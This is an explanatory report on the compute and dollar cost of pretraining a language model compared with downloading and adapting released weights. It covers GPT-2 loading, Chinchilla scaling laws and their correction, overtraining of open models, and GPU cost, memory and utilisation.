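# The Cost of Pretraining a Large Language Model Compared with Loading Released Weights

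## What pretraining produces and what loading released weights means

A large language model is a computer program that takes a stretch of text and estimates which piece of text comes next. Its predictions depend on a very long list of numbers, called parameters, and there are two ways to get good values for them. Pretraining starts from random values and adjusts them little by little over an enormous body of text. The alternative is to download values that someone else has found by pretraining and published, called open weights, and adapt them to the job in hand. Almost no one can afford to pretrain a leading system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing one from scratch at hundreds of millions of US dollars. Small models cost far less to pretrain, but downloading one is still much cheaper.

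### A model trained on one short story

The programming textbook *Build a Large Language Model (From Scratch)* (Raschka, 2024) covers both routes in a single chapter. Readers write the code for the smallest version of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, and pretrain it on one short story. They then load OpenAI's own weights into the same code and continue with those.

The smallest GPT-2 model has 124 million parameters. Each is a decimal number, and nearly all of them are entries in matrices, or rectangular tables of numbers. The program multiplies its numerical representation of the text by these matrices, layer after layer. The values that training gives the parameters are usually called "weights".

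The program takes integers as input, so a companion program, the tokenizer, first splits text into tokens, each often a word or part of one, and replaces each token with an integer. GPT-2's tokenizer has a fixed vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. It converts the story in the book, Edith Wharton's "The Verdict", from 20,479 characters into 5,145 tokens, or about four characters per token.

At every position in the text the model assigns a probability to each of the 50,257 tokens. Training looks at only one of those probabilities, the one for the token that really came next. The resulting score is the next-token loss:

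$$L = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln p_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability the model gave the correct token at position $i$, and $n$ is the number of positions. The loss would be 0 for a perfect predictor and ln 50,257, or about 10.8, for one that spread its guesses uniformly over the vocabulary. In *Pretraining on Unlabeled Data*, the code notebook for the chapter, Raschka measures a loss of 10.99 on the story before any training. This is slightly worse than uniform guessing, and the model generates gibberish ("refres RexMeCHicular stren").

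Pretraining repeats one step many times. The program takes a batch of text, computes the loss, works out which way to change each parameter to lower that loss, and moves the parameter slightly in that direction. Raschka trains on the first nine tenths of the story, going through it ten times, and holds back the last tenth as a test. Loss on the training part falls to 0.39, meaning the model typically gives the right token a probability of about 68%. On the held-back tenth, the loss gets no lower than 6.13 and ends at 6.45, a typical probability of about 1 in 630. Raschka points out that by then passages of the output match the story word for word. The model has memorised its text, which is called overfitting, and has learned very little about English in general. Thomas (2025), a reader who blogged about working through the book, reports in *Writing an LLM from scratch, part 22* that the training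 took just under eleven seconds on an RTX 3090, a graphics card for home computers.

Eleven seconds of training doesn't produce a usable model because 5,145 tokens is far too little text. OpenAI trained GPT-2 on 40 gigabytes of web text (OpenAI, *Better language models and their implications*, 2019), roughly two million times as much as Wharton's story. Raschka chose the story because it is out of copyright and short enough for the code to finish in minutes on a laptop. He estimates that pretraining on a large body of text costs tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars, and gives that as the reason for loading OpenAI's weights instead. The figure looks too high for a model this small. Thomas (2026), in *Writing an LLM from scratch, part 32a*, describes training a model of about the same size at home in two days, though it was not as good as OpenAI's. Thomas (2025), in *Writing an LLM from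 scratch, part 28*, suggests a stronger reason for the book's choice, which is that not every reader has the hardware.

### What OpenAI released, and what it kept

A saved copy of a model's weights is called a checkpoint. *Saving and Loading Models* (Inkawhich, 2018) explains that in PyTorch, the software library Raschka's code uses, this is a dictionary that pairs each layer's name with that layer's numbers. Someone who plans to pause a training run and resume it later should also save the state of the optimizer, the part of the training code that uses running statistics to calculate how far to move each parameter. This makes the file two or three times larger. OpenAI's main file for the small GPT-2 is 498 megabytes, almost exactly four bytes per parameter, which leaves no room for optimizer state. Someone who downloads it can still train the model further, but the optimizer has to rebuild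 its statistics from scratch.

The checkpoint holds a base model, which has only been through pretraining. A base model continues text, so it may well follow a question with another question, since lists of questions are common on the web and nothing in its training rewarded an answer. People change this by finetuning, which is further training that starts from the loaded weights and uses a much smaller, chosen dataset. Raschka's later chapters finetune GPT-2 once to sort text into categories and once to follow instructions. In an early example from OpenAI, GPT-2 finetuned on Amazon reviews could write a review for a given star rating and product category.

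GPT-2 also shows how little a developer has to release for a model to count as "open weights". In February 2019 OpenAI published the smallest model with code for generating text from it, but withheld the training code, the dataset and the larger models, citing the risk of misuse. (The announcement gives 117 million parameters for this smallest model, while Raschka gives 124 million.) OpenAI then released the larger models in stages, ending with the full version of 1.5 billion parameters. Anyone can now run or finetune these models, but nobody can repeat the training run from what OpenAI published, because it never released the full dataset or the training code. GPT-2 is therefore an open-weight model but not an open-recipe one, the term used here for a model released with enough data, code and settings for others to train it again.

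### Loading, step by step

Loading starts with building the same architecture with random weights. A small settings file that comes with the download specifies GPT-2's dimensions: a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, a context length of 1,024 tokens (the most text the model can take in at once), 768 numbers to represent each token, and 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. Attention is the mechanism that relates tokens to one another. Raschka's own training run used a context of 256 tokens, to reduce the load on readers' laptops, and left out the bias vectors in the attention layers, a small set of extra parameters that modern models mostly omit. OpenAI's model uses both the longer context and the bias vectors, so readers must restore them before the weights will fit.

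A function then copies each block of saved numbers into its slot. It fills the embedding table, which has one row of 768 numbers for every token in the vocabulary, then a similar table for positions in the text, then sixteen matrices and vectors for each of the 12 layers. OpenAI stored each layer's query, key and value matrices, which are used in attention, side by side as one wide matrix, so the function splits it in three. It also swaps their rows and columns, because OpenAI's code laid them out the other way round. The function copies the embedding table twice, because GPT-2 uses the same numbers to represent incoming tokens and to score candidates for the next one. In all, the function makes 197 assignments and does no training.

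The text must also go through the tokenizer that OpenAI used. Raschka's readers were already using it before their own training run, so they have nothing to change. In practice, a library handles most of this. *Behind the pipeline*, a lesson from Hugging Face, the company that hosts most openly shared models, shows one command that fetches the tokenizer and another that fetches the model. Both use the same checkpoint name, so the tokenizer matches the model.

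Last, the reader generates some text to check that the weights loaded correctly. From the prompt "Every effort moves you", the loaded model continues "toward finding an ideal new way to practice something!" Raschka takes coherent output as proof that the loading worked, reasoning that even a small mistake would have prevented it. That is a little strong, because a slightly wrong constant might leave the text fluent but a bit worse. Measuring the loss on ordinary prose would be a stricter test, though a glance at the output is enough to catch the mistakes people usually make.

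### When the pieces do not match

Loading a matrix of the wrong shape is harmless because the program stops. Raschka's function compares dimensions before each copy and reports a "Shape mismatch" if they differ, as when a reader tries to put OpenAI's table of 1,024 positions into a model built for 256. Putting a matrix of the right shape in the wrong place is worse. The query, key and value matrices in the small GPT-2 are each 768 by 768, so a programmer who confuses two of them, or forgets to swap rows and columns, gets no error message, and the model produces bad text. PyTorch also has a setting, described by Inkawhich, that skips any saved matrix whose name has no counterpart in the new model. People use it to reuse part of a model deliberately, but if a layer name is misspelt, that layer keeps its random starting values.

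Using the wrong tokenizer also raises no error message. The word "I" is token 40 in GPT-2's vocabulary, but token 1045 in the tokenizer for DistilBERT, the small model in Hugging Face's lesson. If GPT-2 receives DistilBERT's token numbers, it looks up "I" in row 1045 of its embedding table, which holds valid numbers for an unrelated piece of text. Every later calculation then runs normally on the wrong input. NVIDIA's *Tokenizer Alignment*, a documentation page on testing models, warns that an evaluation score is not meaningful if the test software and the model tokenize differently.

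This matters to anyone whose text suits the original tokenizer badly, for instance because the vocabulary breaks words in their language into tiny fragments. According to one answer in the Hugging Face forum thread *Do you have to use a model card's accompanying tokenizer?*, replacing the tokenizer means at least retraining the embedding table, which may also need a different number of rows. Researchers have found methods that require less training. *Zero-Shot Tokenizer Transfer* (2024) describes a second neural network that produces a new embedding table for the old model. This closes much of the gap in quality, and continued training on fewer than a billion tokens improves the result further. *Training-Free Tokenizer Transplantation via Orthogonal Matching Pursuit* (2025) avoids training altogether by building each new row from rows for tokens that both vocabularies share. It reports much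 smaller losses in performance than simple substitutes such as filling the new rows with an average. Still, most people who load a model keep its original tokenizer.

### A cost paid once

Whoever pretrains a model pays for the whole run before the model is useful, and the cost is the same however many people later use it. Others can then copy the released weights by downloading them, which leaves the original intact. Raschka downloaded the small GPT-2 in 69 seconds. He later converted OpenAI's files to PyTorch's format and put them online for others, who can share them again.

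If pretraining a model costs $F$ and copying it costs $c$, then $n$ teams that each pretrain an equivalent model spend $nF$ in total. If one team pretrains it and the rest copy it, the total is $F + (n-1)c$, which barely grows as more teams join because $c$ is close to zero. Hugging Face's *LLM Course documentation* makes this the main argument for sharing weights, saying that training from scratch every time would mean "huge, unnecessary global costs" in energy as well as money.

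A model can be trained once and then run as many copies. The research group Epoch AI calls this "train-once-deploy-many" and treats it as a basic economic advantage of AI over human workers, who have to be trained one at a time. Each copy still takes computing power to run, and in Epoch AI's simple model, doubling the output from the same trained model takes double the computing power. Even when the weights are free, whoever runs them needs a machine and has to pay for the electricity.

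### Three ways for a small team to get a model

A small team can pretrain a model, load released weights and adapt them, or pay to use a model that another company hosts.

A team that pretrains a model has to collect and clean a very large body of text, rent or buy chips for the full run, pay people who know how to keep such a run going, and cover the cost of trial runs and failures. At the end it owns a base model, which it must finetune for most purposes. Bengio and colleagues describe finetuning as needing only moderate computing power but being highly labour-intensive. The team must then pay for the machines that run the finished model for its users.

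A team that loads released weights avoids the cost of pretraining, but it still pays to gather finetuning examples, train on them for a comparatively short run, test the model, and run the machines that serve it. The team also has to spend time choosing among the available models and reading their licences, and it has to accept the architecture, tokenizer and training data that other people chose.

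With a hosted model, the provider keeps the weights on its own computers and answers requests through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program call another. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a firm that builds a customer-service chatbot on another company's model. Such a firm needs no training run or chips of its own. It pays for the software around the model and then for each request, at prices the provider can change. This is often the cheapest way to start when traffic is light. Running its own copy is worth the trouble for a team mostly when use is heavy and steady.

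## How the compute needed grows with parameters and tokens

The one-off cost of pretraining depends mainly on how much arithmetic the run takes, and anyone can estimate that before starting. Only two numbers matter much: how many parameters the model has, N, and how many tokens it trains on, D. The unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, a single addition or multiplication of two decimal numbers. A run needs about

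$$C \approx 6ND$$

of them.

### Where the 6 comes from

To run the model on one token (the forward pass), the program multiplies each parameter in the model's matrices by an incoming number and adds the result to a running sum. This takes 2 FLOP per parameter, or about 2N FLOP for a model with N parameters.

Training adds a backward pass, which calculates how a small change in each parameter would affect the loss. The program goes through the layers in reverse and does two multiplications at each matrix, each as large as the one in the forward pass. One calculates how each entry in the matrix affects the loss, which the optimizer uses to update the parameters. The other calculates how each input to the matrix affects the loss, which the program uses to do the same calculations for the previous layer. The backward pass therefore takes about 4N FLOP per token, for a total of 6N. Updating the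 parameters adds almost no compute, because it happens once per batch, and *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) used batches of about half a million tokens.

For the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, this comes to 744 million FLOP per token. D counts every token the model processes, including repeats, so Raschka's ten passes over most of a short story total about 46,000 tokens and require about 34 trillion FLOP.

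The approximation works well at ordinary context lengths. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, added up the operations one by one for six models of 73 million to 6.8 billion parameters and got totals between 0.99 and 1.10 times 6ND.

6ND leaves out the part of attention that compares tokens with one another, which uses no parameters and grows with the length of the context. By Kaplan and colleagues' count, it adds a fraction $n_{ctx}/(12\,d_{model})$ to the compute, where $n_{ctx}$ is the context length and $d_{model}$ is how many numbers represent each token. For the small GPT-2, that is 1,024/(12 × 768), or 11%. In a model with a $d_{model}$ of 4,096, a common width at 7 billion parameters, it is 8% for a context of 4,096 tokens. At 131,072 tokens, these comparisons would take 2.7 times as much compute as everything else together.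 Developers usually limit this by pretraining on short contexts and lengthening them in a brief final stage. Some also change the attention mechanism, which may explain a difference in how long finished models take to start answering. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* page lists measurements from September 2026 in which that delay grew with the square of the context length for GPT-5.6, but almost in proportion to it for Claude 5.

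For a mixture-of-experts model, N in 6ND should count only the parameters active for each token. The layers of these models contain many parallel blocks of parameters, called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. The model does no arithmetic with the rest. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a Google model with 26 billion parameters, of which 4 billion are active. Training it takes about 24 billion FLOP per token, against 156 billion for a dense model of the same size, which uses all its parameters for every token. On a leaderboard where people compare answers blind, it scored 1438, close to the 1451 of Google's dense 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4, which needs nearly eight times as much compute per token. The design reduces arithmetic but not memory, since the machine still has to hold all 26 billion parameters.

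### A bigger model or more text

A compute budget fixes the product of parameters (N) and training tokens (D), but not the split between them. The same compute could train a 10-billion-parameter model on 20 billion tokens or a 1-billion-parameter model on 200 billion tokens. The compute-optimal split is the one that gives the lowest loss.

Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, gave the first influential answer to how compute should be divided between parameters and tokens. They concluded that the best N grows as $C^{0.73}$ and D only as $C^{0.27}$, so someone with ten times the compute should train a model about five times larger on slightly less than twice the text. Developers followed this advice. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, fewer than two per parameter. DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion parameters and trained on the same number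 of tokens, about one per parameter.

Hoffmann and colleagues, also at DeepMind, showed that these models were too large for the compute used to train them. They trained more than 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, and estimated the best split of compute between parameters and tokens in three ways. In one, they trained models of several sizes for different lengths of time and noted which size had the lowest loss at each level of compute. In another, they fixed nine compute budgets and varied the model's size within each. As size increased, the loss fell and then rose, and the lowest point gave the best size for that budget. Both methods implied that parameters and tokens should grow at about the same rate, with roughly 20 tokens per parameter. A model of 1 billion parameters would need 20.2 billion tokens, and one of 67 billion would need 1.5 trillion.

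They tested this by training a model called Chinchilla with the same compute as Gopher but a quarter of the parameters (70 billion) and more than four times the tokens (1.4 trillion). On MMLU, a test of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6% and Gopher 60.0%. They acknowledge that this is their only comparison at large scale. In a smaller comparison, with $10^{21}$ FLOP, a model with 2.8 billion parameters also beat one with 4.7 billion, the size given by Kaplan and colleagues' rule.

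Part of the disagreement seems to come from the learning rate, which sets how far the parameters move at each step and normally shrinks during a run. Kaplan and colleagues used one schedule for every run length. According to Hoffmann and colleagues, this made shorter training look less effective than it is, because the learning rate was still high when Kaplan's team took the measurement. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) points to a simpler cause. Kaplan and colleagues left the embedding table out of N and studied mostly small models, where that table is a large share of all parameters (about 31% in the small GPT-2).

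### The loss formula and its correction

For their third method, Hoffmann and colleagues fitted a formula for the loss at the end of training:

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

They reported E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

E is the loss that would remain for an ideal model with unlimited training. It is above zero because earlier text does not fully determine what comes next. For example, "She ordered a" could continue in many ways. The term with N is the penalty for a limited number of parameters, and the term with D is the penalty for a limited amount of training text. Both penalties shrink slowly as N and D grow. With α at 0.34, halving the parameter penalty takes nearly eight times as many parameters. The constants depend on the tokenizer and the text, so these losses can't be compared directly with the ones Raschka measured on a short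 story.

The published values implied about 70 tokens per parameter at Chinchilla's scale, which conflicted with the ratio of about 20 that the other two methods gave and that Chinchilla was trained on. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered about 240 of the original data points from a chart, reading each model's loss from the colour of its dot, and fitted the formula again. Their corrected values are E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658.

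Besiroglu and colleagues found two mistakes in the original paper. It rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data penalty by about 13% at 100 billion tokens. More seriously, the fitting program stopped before it reached the best values because it averaged the errors over the data points instead of summing them. DeepMind's team confirmed this. The early stop also explains the paper's narrow error ranges, which Besiroglu and colleagues estimated would have taken about 600,000 training runs to justify.

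The refit makes the third method agree with the other two. For a fixed compute budget, the loss is lowest where $\alpha A/N^{\alpha} = \beta B/D^{\beta}$. At that point, moving a little compute from parameters to tokens no longer lowers the loss. Solving this with the corrected numbers gives about 23 tokens per parameter for a 1-billion-parameter model, 21 for 7 billion and 18 for 70 billion.

Twenty tokens per parameter is still only a rule of thumb. Besiroglu and colleagues note that DeepSeek's developers found a lower ratio worked best with higher-quality text. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) concludes that the Chinchilla guidance still holds despite the known errors. But *Skaling* (Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Meta, proposes a different formula, whose optimal ratio moves further from Chinchilla's as compute grows and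 differs from it a hundredfold at the scale of the largest runs. That difference would matter a great deal to a leading laboratory but much less to a small team, whose budget lies inside or near the range that researchers have tested directly.

### Ten times the parameters, a hundred times the compute

At 20 tokens per parameter, D is 20N, so

$$C = 6N \times 20N = 120N^2$$

Compute grows with the square of the model's size, because a model with ten times the parameters needs ten times the arithmetic for every token and ten times as many tokens.

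| Parameters | Tokens at 20 per parameter | Compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 163 million | 3.3 billion | $3.2\times10^{18}$ |
| 561 million | 11.2 billion | $3.8\times10^{19}$ |
| 1 billion | 20 billion | $1.2\times10^{20}$ |
| 1.9 billion | 38 billion | $4.3\times10^{20}$ |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | $5.9\times10^{21}$ |
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | $5.9\times10^{23}$ |

Three of these rows are real hobby-scale runs. Thomas trained the 163-million-parameter model at home in two days. It has the GPT-2 design but stores the embedding table twice, which adds parameters. The models of 561 million and 1.9 billion parameters come from nanochat, a project by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who also followed the rule of 20.

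A model keeps improving past 20 tokens per parameter, but Thomas describes that ratio as the point past which the same compute would have been better used on a larger model. The rule assumes that the builder can choose any model size and cares only about the loss at the end of training, and most makers of released models meet neither condition.

### Why released models train for so much longer

Someone has to run the finished model. Each token it reads or writes takes a forward pass, at 2N FLOP, so over its lifetime a model uses

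$$6N D_{train} + 2N D_{use}$$

where $D_{use}$ is the number of tokens it handles in service. A smaller N reduces both terms, and a builder can make up for the smaller size by training on more text. This is overtraining: spending more on training than a given quality strictly requires, to get a smaller model that is cheaper to run.

*Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (Sardana, Portes and colleagues, 2024) uses the original Chinchilla coefficients to calculate how much compute a developer saves by training a smaller model on more text. If a developer wants the quality of a compute-optimal 13-billion-parameter model and expects it to handle 2 trillion tokens in use, training a 7-billion-parameter model for longer reaches the same loss and cuts the total compute for training and use by 17%. For the quality of a 30-billion-parameter model and 10 trillion tokens of use, the best choice is a 13.6-billion-parameter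 model trained on 2.84 times as much text, which saves 28%.

The case against the compute-optimal design is stronger when measured in money than in FLOP. Generating text one token at a time can use as little as about 1% of a chip's peak speed, compared with 40 to 60% during training, so each FLOP costs far more during generation. For a model of Chinchilla's quality that handles 2 trillion tokens in use, Sardana and colleagues find that the compute-optimal design needs only 1.3% more FLOP over its lifetime than the design that needs the fewest, but costs 36% more than the cheapest design.

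Makers of open-weight models have a further reason to train well past the compute-optimal point. They train the model once, but thousands of other people run it, often on a single graphics card whose memory limits how large N can be. Longer training improves the model without making it too large for the card.

They have been doing so for years, and the amounts have grown:

| Model | Tokens | Tokens per parameter | Compute (FLOP) | Multiple of its compute-optimal run |
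|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B (2023) | 1 trillion | 143 | $4.2\times10^{22}$ | 7 |
| Llama 2 7B (2023) | 2 trillion | 286 | $8.4\times10^{22}$ | 14 |
| Llama 3 8B (2024) | 15 trillion | 1,875 | $7.2\times10^{23}$ | 94 |
| Gemma 2 9B (2024) | 8 trillion | 889 | $4.3\times10^{23}$ | 44 |
| Gemma 3 12B (2025) | 12 trillion | 1,000 | $8.6\times10^{23}$ | 50 |
| Index-1.9B (report 2026) | 2.8 trillion | 1,474 | $3.2\times10^{22}$ | 74 |

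The token counts for Meta's Llama models come from Sardana and colleagues, and those for Google's Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 come from *A Dialectic Pipeline for Improving LLM Robustness* (2026) and *Domain Adapted Large Language Models for Additive Manufacturing* (2026). The compute figures are 6ND. Google trained Gemma 3 by distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate the predictions of a larger one, so its figure is too low because it leaves out the compute used to train and run the larger model. Google describes the pretraining of Gemma 4, its 2026 successor, as similar. Index-1.9B comes from the Chinese video company Bilibili, and the *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) credits the recent progress of models with 1 to 3 billion parameters to better data and to training "well beyond compute-optimal token budgets".

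For example, training a 7-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens, about as many as Llama 3 used, takes $6.3\times10^{23}$ FLOP. That is about 107 times as much as the compute-optimal run for that size, and slightly more than the compute-optimal run for a model with ten times the parameters. At this report's reference rates (an Nvidia H100 chip running at 40% of its peak speed, for 3 dollars an hour), the compute-optimal run for the 7-billion-parameter model costs about 12,000 dollars and the longer run about 1.3 million. A small team can afford the compute-optimal run, but the checkpoint it could download for free comes from the longer one.

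### How large is the gap?

In the loss formula with the corrected coefficients, the size penalty for 7 billion parameters is 0.182 however long training lasts. The data penalty is 0.175 after the small team's 140 billion tokens and 0.032 after the released model's 15 trillion. The predicted losses are therefore 2.17 for the team's model and 2.03 for the released one, a gap of 0.14. With that gap, the released model would typically give the correct next token about 15% more probability than the team's model.

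Small differences in loss can matter a lot. By the same formula, Chinchilla's loss is only about 0.026 lower than Gopher's, yet Chinchilla answered 7.6 percentage points more of the MMLU questions correctly. The loss gap between the two 7-billion-parameter models is more than five times as large. A given drop in loss doesn't add the same number of points at every level, so this comparison can suggest the order of magnitude of the effect but can't predict a score.

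For smaller models the gap is wider. At 1.9 billion parameters, going from nanochat's 38 billion tokens to Index-1.9B's 2.8 trillion lowers the predicted loss by 0.22. (Those two models trained on different text, in different languages, so this compares the lengths of training and not the models themselves.)

A team could also try to match the released 7-billion-parameter model with a model of a different size. By the corrected formula, training a model of about 30 billion parameters on about 580 billion tokens would do this with the least compute. That takes $1.0\times10^{23}$ FLOP, a sixth of the released model's training compute but 18 times that of the team's compute-optimal run. The resulting model would also take four times as much compute to run as the released one.

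### How far to trust the estimate

The calculation extrapolates well beyond the data behind it. Hoffmann and colleagues trained on at most about 500 billion tokens, a thirtieth of the 15 trillion in the example's long run. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (Kricheli, Reid and colleagues, 2026) puts the highest ratio in those experiments at 341 tokens per parameter, compared with 2,143 in the long run.

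Sardana and colleagues trained 47 models with 10 to 10,000 tokens per parameter and found that loss kept falling as the ratio increased. They reached 10,000 only with their smallest model, which had 150 million parameters, and stopped at 1,000 or below for the rest.

The size of the gap is less certain. When Sardana and colleagues fitted the Chinchilla formula only to their runs with up to 100 tokens per parameter, the resulting coefficients gave a gap of about 0.42 between the two 7-billion-parameter models. The coefficients fitted to all their runs give about 0.20, so a formula based on short runs can exaggerate the value of extra text by a factor of two. The corrected Chinchilla fit also rests mostly on short runs, so its estimate of 0.14 may be too high. But 0.14 is already lower than the 0.20 from Sardana and colleagues' full set of runs, though they used different data and a different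 architecture. The original Chinchilla coefficients, before rounding, also give 0.20.

Videau and colleagues measured this kind of error. They fitted the Chinchilla formula to two large sets of training runs and used it to predict runs they had held back. For runs with more tokens than any in the fit, the predicted loss was off by 1.4 to 2.0% on average. When the models were also larger than any in the fit, it was off by 2.5% in one set and 5.2% in the other. On a loss of about 2, an error of 2% is 0.04 and one of 5% is 0.10, which is most of the gap. They attribute the errors to the formula's assumption that parameters and tokens affect loss independently, when extra text helps a larger model more. Their own formula, which adds one exponent to link the two, cut the 5.2% error to 0.7% but the 2.5% error only to 2.3%.

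Extrapolation can work when the small runs are well chosen. Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, predicted the loss of a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on 900 billion tokens, or 640 per parameter, from experiments that used 300 times less compute. They trained one of their small models on 320 tokens per parameter. Kricheli and colleagues explain why including such a run helps. If every run uses the same ratio of tokens to parameters, the size penalty and the data penalty shrink together, so researchers cannot determine which of them is responsible for an improvement. In Kricheli and colleagues' experiments, fits to more varied runs gave better predictions in 97.3% of comparisons, though the models had at most 77 million parameters.

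A gap of 0.1 to 0.2 at 7 billion parameters is therefore a reasonable estimate. The compute needed to close it is less certain. It is 18 times the team's compute-optimal run under the corrected formula and about 40 times under the original coefficients. Both figures assume that the team and the maker of the checkpoint use equally good data and methods. A team starting now can use better data and methods than DeepMind had in 2022, which helps it catch up with an old checkpoint, but the makers of new checkpoints can use them too.

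## What a training run costs in dollars, and what the project around it costs

The dollar cost of a given amount of compute depends on how much useful arithmetic a rented chip does in an hour and the hourly rental price. The chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), which carry out thousands of multiplications at once.

$$\text{GPU-hours} = \frac{6ND}{\text{peak speed} \times \text{utilisation} \times 3{,}600}$$

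$$\text{Cost} = \text{GPU-hours} \times \text{price per GPU-hour}$$

Peak speed is the most FLOP per second the chip can do, according to its maker. Utilisation is the share of that peak the run uses for useful model arithmetic, and 3,600 is the number of seconds in an hour. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) uses the same formula to estimate what AI companies pay for their runs.

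An H100 has a peak of 989 trillion FLOP per second. At the reference rates of 40% utilisation and 3 dollars per GPU-hour, one GPU-hour yields $1.42\times10^{18}$ FLOP. Training a 7-billion-parameter model on 140 billion tokens takes 4,130 GPU-hours and costs about 12,400 dollars. Training it on 15 trillion tokens takes 442,000 GPU-hours and costs about 1.33 million dollars. For other sizes, the cost at the same rates is 12.64 dollars times the number of parameters in billions times the number of tokens in billions. A compute-optimal run, at 20 tokens per parameter, costs roughly 250 dollars times the square of the number of parameters in billions.

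Cost is proportional to price and inversely proportional to utilisation, so halving utilisation doubles the bill. For the 140-billion-token run:

| Utilisation | GPU-hours | Cost at 1.70 dollars an hour | At 3.00 | At 6.88 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 8,260 | 14,000 | 24,800 | 56,800 |
| 30% | 5,500 | 9,400 | 16,500 | 37,900 |
| 40% | 4,130 | 7,000 | 12,400 | 28,400 |
| 50% | 3,300 | 5,600 | 9,900 | 22,700 |

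The lowest price is from a one-year contract in October 2025, and the highest is Amazon's on-demand rate a year later. The cost of the same run varies tenfold across the table. For 15 trillion tokens, every figure is 107 times larger, so the range is 0.6 to 6.1 million dollars.

Nvidia's data sheet for the H100 lists a peak speed of 1,979 trillion FLOP per second, but that applies only to matrices in which half the entries are zero in a fixed pattern. Ordinary pretraining doesn't use such matrices, so anyone who puts that figure in the formula will underestimate the cost by half. Training with 8-bit instead of 16-bit numbers raises the usable peak, but Denain and Wu found only one model in their sample, MiniMax-M2, whose developer had reported doing so.

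### Why one GPU is not enough

The weights of a 7-billion-parameter model take up 14 gigabytes at two bytes each, which fits within an H100's 80 gigabytes of memory. Training the model takes far more memory. *ZeRO* (Rajbhandari, Rasley and colleagues, 2020), a paper from Microsoft, counts 16 bytes per parameter in the standard setup. The weight takes two bytes, and so does its gradient, which the optimizer uses to determine which way to move the weight. The optimizer also keeps a four-byte copy of the weight, because many updates are too small to register in a 16-bit number, and two running averages, one of the gradient and one of its square, at four bytes each.

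At 16 bytes per parameter, the 7-billion-parameter model needs 112 gigabytes, so it doesn't fit on one H100. The largest model that would fit has 5 billion parameters, and it would leave no room for activations, the intermediate results that the program keeps from the forward pass for the backward pass. Activations can take more space than everything else. For the full GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, Rajbhandari and colleagues count 24 gigabytes for the parameters and their optimizer state and about 60 gigabytes for activations, in a batch of 32 passages of about a thousand tokens each. The program can discard most of the activations and recalculate them when it needs them, which cuts the 60 gigabytes to about 8 but adds about a third to the compute.

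Developers usually split the numbers among several GPUs. A server with eight H100s would hold 14 of the 112 gigabytes on each GPU, leaving plenty of room for activations. Using many GPUs also shortens training. A single H100, if it had enough memory, would need 172 days for the run on 140 billion tokens and 50 years for the one on 15 trillion. Eight would finish the shorter run in three weeks, and 512 would finish the longer one in 36 days.

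Using more GPUs for less time doesn't change the bill as long as utilisation stays the same, since eight GPUs for three weeks cost as much as one GPU for 24 weeks. In practice, utilisation tends to fall as the number of GPUs rises, which increases the bill.

### Why chips run below their peak

A cheap cluster with a slow network can easily make a training run more expensive, because the GPUs have to exchange data and may sit idle while they wait for it. Suppose 64 H100s in eight servers train the 7-billion-parameter model on half a million tokens per batch. At 40% of peak speed, the arithmetic for one batch takes 0.8 seconds. The servers then combine their gradients, and each sends about 25 gigabytes to the others. This takes about 0.06 seconds in a cluster built for training, with a 400-gigabit link for every GPU, but 2 seconds with one 100-gigabit link per server. The program can send some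 gradients while it is still calculating others, but even with perfect overlap, the slower network would leave the GPUs idle for more than half the time and limit utilisation to 17%.

Adding GPUs makes this worse, because each one gets a smaller share of the batch while the amount of data it exchanges stays about the same. A larger batch gives each GPU more to do, but beyond a certain size, each token contributes less to training.

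Memory bandwidth limits utilisation even on a single GPU. An H100 can read about 3.35 trillion bytes a second from its main memory, so to stay busy it has to do nearly 600 operations on every 16-bit number it fetches. Large matrix multiplications manage this by using each number many times. Other steps, such as rescaling the values between layers, do only a few operations per number, so the arithmetic units mostly sit idle. Recomputing activations also lowers reported utilisation, because the extra third of arithmetic isn't counted as useful work. If a run recomputes everything and has a reported utilisation of 40%, its chips are about 53% busy.

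Hardware failures also interrupt training. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Grattafiori, Dubey and colleagues, 2024) reports 419 unexpected interruptions during 54 days of training Meta's largest Llama 3 model on up to 16,384 H100s, and attributes roughly 78% of them to hardware. That is about one interruption every three hours, or one per 50,000 GPU-hours. Training still ran for more than 90% of the time, with utilisation between 38 and 43%. At the same interruption rate per GPU-hour, the run on 140 billion tokens would probably finish without any, and the run on 15 trillion would have about nine.

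An interruption loses the work done since the last checkpoint. With 512 GPUs and a checkpoint every hour, the average loss is half an hour of work, or 256 GPU-hours, worth less than 800 dollars. Restarting also takes time, and a small team on rented machines may have more failures than Meta and take longer to notice them. Even so, broken hardware adds only a few per cent to the bill for a run this size if someone is monitoring the run.

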